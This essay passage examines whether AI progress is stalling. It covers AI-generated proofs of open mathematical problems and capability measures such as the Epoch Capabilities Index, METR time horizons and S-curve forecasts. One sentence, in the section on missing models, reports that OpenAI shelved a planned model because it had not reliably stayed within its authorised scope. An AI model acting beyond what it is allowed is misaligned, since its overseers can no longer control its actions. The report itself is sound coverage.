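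Results are easier to check in mathematics than in any other field. If a proof passes Lean's automatic checks, the theorem is true as stated. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that passing these checks doesn't show that the theorem is new or important.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Companies usually announce their successes without saying how many problems the model failed on, what the attempts cost or how much people helped. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom designed a test that corrects all three omissions. Bloom runs a catalogue of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. In August 2026, 652 of them were still open. He chose 68 conjectures that he thought especially interesting and difficult. Solving any one of them would earn a person a paper in a high-level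 journal.

A model has to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean. It works without human guidance or internet access, but it can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A separate program, built to resist cheating, confirms that the proof establishes exactly the stated conjecture. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

In the first round, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, or 3%, at a cost of about $10,000 per solution. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

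| Problem | Question | Answer from GPT-6 Astra | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n? | No | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours if deleting very few edges makes any finite part two-colourable? | No, if "very few" is strict enough | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from n numbers always involve many more than log n different primes? | Yes, at least about √n | 4 of 4 |
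| 548 | Does every graph with enough edges contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Does every fraction from 1 up to 2 occur as the growth exponent for some two-colourable graph? | Yes | 1 of 3 |

Problem 1, for example, concerns sets of n positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} qualify, and the second has a smaller largest member. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest member could fall below every fixed fraction of 2^n as n grows. He believed it couldn't, and the best earlier construction got down to about 22% of 2^n. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like, although its proof doesn't establish how large the sets must be.

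These results clearly meet the conditions on newness and checking. They probably also meet the condition on difficulty, though that judgement is largely Bloom's. He had criticised earlier claims based on Erdős problems because many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

It is still unclear whether the proofs contain important new ideas. Specialists had worked on problem 548 since 1962, and Astra's proof is short and elegant. It counts certain orderings of the graph's points in two ways, which could be a real insight or a small trick that everyone had missed. Bloom considers the proof for problem 571 the most difficult of the five, and its relation to earlier work isn't yet understood.

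The answers to problems 1 and 74 also contradicted what the people who posed them had expected. A model that could only repeat the prevailing opinion in its data would have favored the wrong answers.

Adamczewski and Bloom made 172 completed attempts with Astra at 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures, and none succeeded. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The scores may understate mathematical ability, because a model can find an argument and still fail to translate it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI disproof that filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

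By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, a quarter of the set in under three months. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and on any budget, so it isn't a score. Many of the solutions came from a large release of manuscripts by OpenAI.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September OpenAI announced a much more famous result, about the equations of fluid flow:

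∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that some quantity becomes infinite. The much simpler equation dx/dt = x² has solutions that do this. Starting from x = 1 at t = 0, the solution is x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

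*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that about ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours, writing about 130 billion tokens. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The proof covers the versions of the problem with an outside force, not the unforced versions most people mean by the name. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, nevertheless said that the problem "has apparently been settled".

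The problem had been open for about 90 years, so it easily meets the condition on difficulty. It is less clear how much of the idea came from the AI system. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to produce singularities with an irregular force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, extended it to smooth forces for two related systems of equations and posted their proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), they alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. Even if OpenAI's denial is true, people had already worked out much of the approach, so the proof is weaker evidence of AI originality than its fame suggests.

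Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. But Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

A less famous result from August shows more clearly what a model can contribute. The Riemann Hypothesis says that a certain infinite set of points, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of them. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. Claude generated over 600 initial ideas, divided the work among about sixty copies and raised the proven share to more than 66%. People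 then condensed the argument, checked it for gaps and had it formalised in Lean. An independent proof later reached the same figure by another method.

### The 722 manuscripts

Single successes could be lucky picks from many failures, so OpenAI's release of 6 October is useful partly because it is large. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt, using on average the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the claims a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and an answer to a question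 about operator algebras open since the 1940s.

The 372 groups equal about 9% of the problems posed, but that isn't a success rate, because OpenAI published only what it judged significant and one problem could lead to several results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. He also said people should treat the claims about a single agent and prompt as unverified until others can replicate them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

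About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. If each group has one main result, that is roughly 156 theorems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen manuscripts. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the proofs without a Lean version. Even if all of those failed, well over a hundred machine-checked results would remain.

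Mathematicians disagree more about the quality of the work than about whether most of it is true. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era and matters more than the Navier–Stokes proof. A true theorem that nobody understands is still evidence against a limit on what models can find, but it gives other researchers much less to build on.

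On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Under the hypothesis, there is some constant δ above zero for which the worst cases with n variables take at least about 2^(δn) steps. If δ is 0.1, every ten extra variables double this minimum. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm would grow more slowly than 2^(δn) for every δ above zero.

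If the refutation holds, it is especially strong evidence against the argument from imitation. Most researchers assumed the hypothesis was true and hundreds of papers relied on it, so a system that only imitated that literature would have agreed with them. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the bound proved in Lean is slightly weaker than the paper's but still refutes the hypothesis. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic has also announced a refutation. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are organising a review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted it. They said that people shouldn't take their involvement as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

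On the same day, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examine it, so the claim is only weak evidence for now.

### Discovery by program search

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Genewein and colleagues list faster matrix multiplication and improvements to chip circuits among its results.

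The ordinary way of multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one for complex numbers that takes 48. The saving compounds when a program splits a huge matrix into blocks, then splits those blocks, and so on. After ten rounds the number of multiplications falls by

1 − (48/49)^10 ≈ 19%

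Anyone can check such a method by multiplying it out. The third condition is meant to exclude results like this one, which relied heavily on thousands of scored trials. The language model's proposals made the search feasible, but people supplied the goal, the scoring rule and the concepts. AlphaEvolve therefore shows that a system can surpass the best human result without any new concept, but this approach only helps on tasks where a program can score each attempt.

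### Research outside mathematics

Most other fields have no equivalent of Lean, so discoveries there are harder to confirm. One good test would be to give AI systems questions from real research and have experts judge the results. If nobody had published the answers, they couldn't have been in the training data.

The First Proof project has tested this in mathematics, as Adamczewski and Bloom describe. In its second round, the organisers gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had already solved in their own work, with short proofs that nobody had published. Thirty expert referees reviewed the answers without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one answer passed.

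A version for laboratory science would need many projects, because a few failures are weak evidence. Given two projects, an agent that succeeds half the time would fail both 25% of the time, and even one that succeeds 75% of the time would fail both about 6% of the time.

Gusev and Bernal Neira ran a looser test on ordinary theoretical research. They gave groups of commercially available agents a topic or a field, access to papers and tools, and an instruction to make real progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take months, and they don't claim that all of the work is correct or new. They think much of it resembles the incremental work that makes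 up most of a scientist's output. The agents also proposed experiments in a sixth area, which nobody had yet carried out.

### Models trained only on old text

A more direct test would train a model only on text from before some date and see whether it could reach later ideas. This is Hassabis's Einstein test with the later physics actually removed. A convincing version would have to go through several steps:

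1. Choose a date, and remove every later text from the training data, including modern introductions and footnotes in old books.
2. Before training, choose some later discoveries as targets, along with rival ideas of the period that turned out to be wrong.
3. Give the model the observations that scientists had at the time, without hints.
4. Have experts grade its proposals mixed in with real ones from the period, without knowing which are which.

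Leaks are hard to prevent. If a collection has 50 million documents and only one in 100,000 has the wrong date, 500 later documents get in, and a few of them might explain relativity. Prompts can also leak part of the answer. If there are 1,000 equally plausible ways to revise Newton's physics and the prompt narrows them to ten, it has supplied about 6.6 of the roughly 10 bits of information needed to find the right one.

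A clear success would be very hard to reconcile with the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems taught with human concepts can't form new ones. A failure would be weaker evidence, because old text is scarce and the model might fail only because it was too small. If 100 billion usable tokens survived from before 1905, then at 20 tokens per parameter they would suit a model of about five billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

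Open problems provide a partial substitute. No model that Epoch AI had evaluated by late October had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, and nobody had solved any of the 68 conjectures before August. Like a scientist before a discovery, those models therefore had no existing solution to learn from, but they had full-sized training data and their answers were strictly graded. The conjectures can't test whether a model can invent a concept, because each is already stated in terms that mathematicians have defined.

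### Where the successes cluster

A sceptic can accept all the verified results and still expect progress to stall. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in News India Times that AI has transformed mathematics, coding and weather forecasting because these fields have plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear right answers. Curing cancer is different because it requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. He expects AI's power to grow less steeply because people apply intelligence first where feedback is best, which leaves the problems where intelligence is worth less. A sceptic can add that people had already defined every concept in the famous open problems. On this view, AI is completing the part of knowledge that existing ideas and automatic checking can reach, and progress will slow sharply beyond it.

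This fits the evidence well, but it is no longer the original argument about data. People write mathematical text just as they write biological and philosophical text, so if imitating people limited what models could do, it should have stopped them in mathematics too. The results suggest that feedback is scarce, and developers can sometimes get more of it by building better checkers or running more experiments.

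The clustering also arises partly because people count only confirmed discoveries. Suppose that models make ten real discoveries a year in each of two fields. In the first, a program confirms all ten immediately, while in the second, experts confirm only one within the year. People would then count ten successes in the first field and one in the second, although the models were equally good at both. A short list of discoveries in biology is therefore weak evidence that models can't make them.

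The point about concepts is harder to answer. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures solving problems, not finding them, and that in much of mathematics finding the right question is harder. Models may be able to do some of this. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the questions in the October release itself, because those questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI had not responded to Scientific American's question about this.

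Better evidence would be a definition or method that a model introduced and mathematicians adopted because it made other problems easier. On problem 1, the conceptual step came from a human. Astra built its counterexample from a sequence of matrices, and Bloom, trying to understand why it worked, recast the argument in terms of lattices, which he found more natural.

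## What the measurements and past predictions of a wall show

The broadest measure of AI ability rose about twice as fast in 2025 and 2026 as in the two years before. Some narrower measures look flatter, and METR's time horizons, probably the best-known measure, have become unreliable for the strongest models. Critics and journalists have said at least three times since 2022 that AI progress had hit a wall, and each time it continued.

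### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test stops being useful once models answer nearly everything on it. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a first version based on nearly 40 benchmarks, and there are now more than fifty, according to Globaia. The method, which Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduced, gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

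score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Old and new models needn't have taken the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. The units are a convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

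| Release | Record holder | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

Epoch AI calculates that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models learn through RL to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year. Reasoning may not fully explain the acceleration, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, five months before those models appeared. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the rate rose at that point from about 8 to about 15 points a year, and warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

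By late 2026 the record on the index had reached 174, according to Globaia. Epoch AI's trend line, extended from the data it had on 1 September, reaches 168.8 in early December, with a 90% prediction interval of 165.2 to 175.0. The record is about five points above the line, or four months ahead of it, but within the interval. The comparison is rough because the two figures probably come from different editions of the index. Globaia puts GPT-4 at 122, four points below Epoch AI's figure.

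A plateau would be slow to show up against the same interval. If progress had stopped with Claude Fable 5 in June, the record wouldn't have dropped out of the interval until mid-September. If progress stopped today, with the record at 174, and the interval kept rising at the same rate, the record wouldn't drop out until about August 2027. The index is good evidence against a wall at the level of 2024 or 2025, but it can't yet rule out a wall at the present level.

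The scale also can't show whether a year's gain of 14 points represents the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2024. That gain is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Scores could rise in a straight line while progress in what people can use the models for speeds up or slows down. The benchmarks mostly cover work that is easy to grade.

### Time horizons

The time horizons in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve of the form

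p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model can run. The people doing the tasks also have little background on them, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours, and an experienced one perhaps sooner.

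According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), AI models' time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. With METR's older set of tasks, the figure was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, although the models hadn't changed. The measured growth rate therefore depends noticeably on the choice of tasks.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file, as of 6 October 2026. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

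| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than eleven times the bottom. If time horizons double every 131 days, that range equals about 15 months of progress, so one such measurement could hide a year-long plateau. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model solves nearly all the long tasks METR has, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200. Newsroom America later reported that an updated chart showed continued gains on checkable tasks, but exact values above 16 hours would mean little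 unless METR had also added longer tasks.

### Measures that look flatter

The 80% horizon seems to have stalled. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by only 6%, so the newer model was much better at long tasks but only slightly more dependable on shorter ones. In METR's curve, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon grew from about 6 for Opus 4.5 to about 10 for Opus 4.6. This matters because people can't leave a system to work unsupervised if it fails one time in five on tasks of little more than an hour.

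However, the 80% horizon rose by a factor of 1.43 in the 73 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, close to the 1.47 expected from a doubling every 131 days. It looks flat mainly because the 50% horizon grew unusually fast, and METR finds that the two trends are very similar over longer periods. The intervals are also too wide for three models to establish a plateau.

A second flat series comes from OpenAI. Naam reads the results as showing that the company's agents have made little progress on its internal research tasks, while their benchmark scores have risen sharply. These tasks are real assignments from a leading laboratory, so they are closer to what matters for superintelligence than most benchmarks. If the series is as flat as he thinks, it is the best evidence for a plateau in research ability.

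But a success rate on real work can stay flat while ability rises, if staff give better agents harder assignments. Suppose half the assignments are easy and half are hard, and agents complete 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Their overall rate is 55%. Better agents complete 95% and 40%, but staff now make three-quarters of the assignments hard. The overall rate is then

0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.40 ≈ 0.54

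Both success rates rose, but the overall rate fell slightly. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a person reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Testing each new model on the same set of real research tasks would answer the question better.

AI performance on freelance work, which is also real and often messy, has risen rapidly from a low level. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete whole online projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The best system still failed on about 84% of projects, but performance did not plateau over this period.

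Progress can also look small relative to its price. In June, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported that the new model scored only 5.7% higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, at double the price per token. If each small gain kept doubling the price, most customers would soon be unable to afford better models. That hasn't happened so far. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, costs less than Fable 5.1, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scores higher.

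### Full benchmarks and missing models

Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index in September, on which that month's leading models scored 53. In November Fable 5.2 took first place with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Unless the version changed again, the best score rose by 12 points in about two months. Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June, but that was on the older version, so a chart of the two Fable scores would misleadingly show five months without progress.

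Index makers revise their tests because scores on older benchmarks approach the maximum. In the ECI formula, an improvement that raises a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 95% only to 98%. A chart of benchmark scores therefore flattens near the top even when ability rises by the same amount. Errors in the answer key can flatten it sooner by making a perfect score impossible.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated, meaning that the test could no longer reliably separate the top models. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap:

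S = exp(−(gap / uncertainty)²)

For example, if a test has 400 questions and the top five models score between 93% and 95%, the estimated uncertainty is about 7.5 percentage points and S is 0.93, which counts as very high saturation. Older benchmarks were more often saturated. Keeping the questions secret made little difference, but having experts write and select them helped reduce saturation.

At a wall, the best models would instead stay close together well below full marks, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Their index can't detect this on its own, since five models scoring between 30% and 32% on the same test would get an S of 0.98. Stagnation by their definition doesn't prove there is a wall either, because five companies that improve at the same speed will always have similar scores. Identifying a wall depends on whether the whole group's scores stop rising, and for how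 long. Akhtar and colleagues also note that stagnant benchmarks have started to separate models again after a change in method, such as the arrival of reasoning models.

Users can run into the same effect, since someone whose requests a model already handles well may notice little improvement from a better one. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi writes that Fable 5.2 won't be appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but that it is clearly better at difficult, complex or long tasks.

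Gaps in the data can also resemble a plateau, because public charts leave out models that outside testers can't use. After a security incident in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it paused training of its most capable models again in September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how the company then dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The company also gives some models, such as GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved customers.

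At 14 ECI points a year, a two-month delay leaves scores a little over two points below the trend, much less than the width of the prediction interval. Later releases are more informative. After a pause, the next release should recover some of those points, whereas at a wall, new models that used more computing power would score about the same as old ones. In 2026 the pauses barely affected the overall record, because other companies kept releasing models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and then Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index that autumn. A pause by all the leading companies at once would be much harder to tell from a wall.

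The one flat stretch in Epoch AI's data for 2026 came before most of this. After Fable 5 in June, no model released by mid-August beat its score, though GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came within two points. Similarly, after GPT-5 in 2025, the record rose by only 0.3 points in more than three months. The record began rising again after both stretches.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve

A series that has grown exponentially so far may still be the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply, passes a turning point and levels off at a ceiling K. Let E be the value that pure exponential growth would give. The matching S-curve has the value

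h = E / (1 + E/K)

While E is small compared with K, the two are almost the same.

| Exponential value as a share of the ceiling | Shortfall of the S-curve |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% (the turning point) | 50% |

Even at the turning point, the S-curve is only 50% below the exponential, well within METR's interval for Opus 4.6. Early data also can't show how high the ceiling is. If horizons double every 131 days, a ceiling ten times as high, with a turning point about 14 months later, would produce nearly the same early curve. METR declines to fit S-curves partly because small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to trust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't make continued exponential growth more likely.

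In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted S-curves to METR's data to show how fragile the exponential forecast is. They used 15 models, each among the best when released. Their simplest curve passed its turning point on 6 June 2025. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point, and GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes two months later, so this curve's ceiling had to be below roughly four and a half hours.

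This forecast failed almost at once. Its 15 models ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so they didn't include Opus 4.5, which METR had added in December with a horizon of nearly five hours. Four days before the date on the paper, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's newer tasks give longer horizons for recent models and raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, but raising the forecast's ceiling by the same percentage brings it to only about seven hours. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 extends below seven hours, but Mythos Preview later scored even higher than Opus 4.6.

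Ge and colleagues' fitting method contributed to the error. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR works with its logarithm. Under their method, missing a two-hour horizon by 20% counts 900 times as much as missing a four-minute horizon by 20%, so a few recent models determine most of the curve. They acknowledge that their comparison with METR's fit isn't fair, because the methods differ and they tested each curve on the data they had fitted it to.

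Their main model is more interesting. It treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying model:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve, weighted by γ₁ and γ₂. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The paper also proves that a product of several S-curves can keep growing rapidly as its components level off one after another, flattening only after the last one does. Seemingly exponential progress could therefore come from a series of separate inventions, and growth would end if the inventions stopped.

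The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. The reasoning term can at most double after its turning point. Base ability passed its turning point 18 months earlier, so it has less than a doubling left, and probably much less. The horizon should therefore end up roughly twice as long as in June 2026, and certainly less than four times as long.

METR's time horizons can't test this well because they became unreliable just before the two forecasts diverge, but the ECI allows a rough check. If a rise of 14 ECI points a year corresponds to the time horizon doubling every 131 days, each doubling equals about five points. The ECI's rise from 162.5 in June to 174 would then equal 2.3 doublings, or nearly a fivefold increase in the time horizon, which is more than the model allows. This is only moderate evidence against the forecast, because the conversion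 assumes that the two measures kept their old relationship.

There is also evidence against its claim that base ability has levelled off. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, the model can do without writing out its reasoning. The researchers had earlier predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now put GPT-6 Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is loose because their tests are nearly saturated, but even the low end of their wider range, 8 minutes, is ahead of their earlier prediction. RL may also improve answers given without written reasoning, so some of the gain may not come from base ability.

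These results contradict the dates in the fit more than the idea behind it. Ge and colleagues wrote that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives, which can't be determined from the data. If progress continues, a defender of the idea could add a third S-curve for whatever caused it. The idea would then fit any history of growth, and only versions that give dates would be testable.

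### Do the curves bend at expert level?

If Davidson's human-quality ceiling holds models back, progress in each field should slow as models reach the level of its experts. Models reach that level at different times in different fields, whereas a shortage of chips, for example, should slow progress in all fields together. Comparing fields is therefore a better test of the ceiling than looking at the overall trend.

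Scores near 100% have little room to rise, so it is better to compare the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. A rise from 50% to 75% triples the odds, as does a rise from 90% to about 96%.

| Field and test | Earlier score | Later score | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: FrontierMath Tier 4 | Under 10% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | 88% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | More than 60-fold |
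| Coding: FrontierSWE v2 | 56.3% (Fable 5.1, September 2026) | 69.9% (Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 1.8-fold |
| Robot control: RoboDojo | 27.6% (Fable 5.1, September 2026) | 64.9% (Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 4.9-fold |
| Freelance projects: Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 16.1% (July 2026) | 7.5-fold |

A slowdown should appear first in mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports the scores used here, including about 75% for GPT-5.5, released in April. The odds of success nearly doubled each month between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and grew about 1.8-fold a month between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. This is at most a slight slowdown on research-level problems. Models later solved open problems that specialists had failed to solve, so progress in mathematics shows no clear slowdown at expert level.

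AI is still far below expert level in robot control and freelance work. The data-ceiling view expects rapid gains in those fields, so gains there don't count against it. Coding scores would fit a bend best, because the odds grew more slowly in coding than in robotics between the same two models. But the tests differ in how sharply they separate models, so growth in odds isn't directly comparable between them. FrontierSWE would need several more dated scores, and a score for human experts, to show a bend.

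The result in mathematics rules out a ceiling on every field, but there could still be one in fields where no program can check the answers. The test is hard to run there. One possible measure is GDPval-AA, which rates models on realistic office work. Fable 5, the newer model, scored 1,932 Elo points against 1,890 for Opus 4.8, which means it should win about 56% of comparisons. The Decoder describes this as a gain of 2.2%, but that percentage is meaningless because the zero on an Elo scale is arbitrary. The gap is small, as we'd expect if progress were slowing, but Anthropic released the two models less than two weeks apart.

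In other fields where checking is hard, such as research judgment, models are still below experts, so they have not reached the point where the slowdown is predicted. METR also finds that agents perform much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. The quality of their work could therefore already be improving more slowly without the slowdown appearing in automatic scores.

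### Three announcements of a wall

In March 2022 Gary Marcus said that deep learning was hitting a wall. He was right that models would stay unreliable, since they still make errors that no expert would make. He had also argued that neural networks needed help from symbolic methods, and many of today's best results do depend on code and proof checkers. But he was wrong about the wall. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and the ECI record has risen by about 48 points since then. More computing power continued to help, though developers now spend much of it on RL and test-time compute.

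The claims of November 2024 had better evidence behind them. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* summarises reporting by The Information on Orion, OpenAI's next large model. According to employees, the improvement over GPT-4 was far smaller than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Orion might be no better than earlier models at coding. They blamed a shortage of good data and said that synthetic data was making the new model resemble the old ones. Sutskever told Reuters in the same week that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. (His new company had much less money than its rivals, so it stood to benefit if investors believed him.)

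Those reports were largely right about pretraining. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137.6 on the ECI, five points below o1, which had been released two months earlier. That score was slightly above Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning training, so even pretraining had slowed less than the reports suggested. Obsolete said that only returns to pretraining seemed to be flattening and that reasoning models might offer a way forward. But it still expected AI to improve more slowly than before, and AI improved faster. If the trend for models without reasoning training had continued, the record score would be about 147 today, 27 points lower than it is.

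OpenAI had released its first reasoning model two months before the Orion reports, so the way past the obstacle was already public. People couldn't yet know how much this approach would help, or whether anybody could afford it.

The third announcement of a wall followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people had expected a leap like the one to GPT-4 and took the disappointing launch as a sign that progress was ending. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI, where the trend predicted 150.1. It was 24 points above GPT-4, but the improvement seemed small because o3-pro, released two months earlier, was only 2.5 points behind. When companies release models every few weeks, no single release can look like a leap, even if the yearly pace has doubled.

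The record barely moved for the next three months, so the sceptics would have seemed right. It then rose five points before the end of the year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Wiblin (2026) recalls trying to explain why people had become pessimistic about AI and expected AGI later. The mood had reversed by the time he finished, and he calls the piece perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published. Some of the sceptics' points were valid. He finds that models still struggle to run a business and that test-time compute brought smaller gains than people had believed.

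### What failed predictions prove

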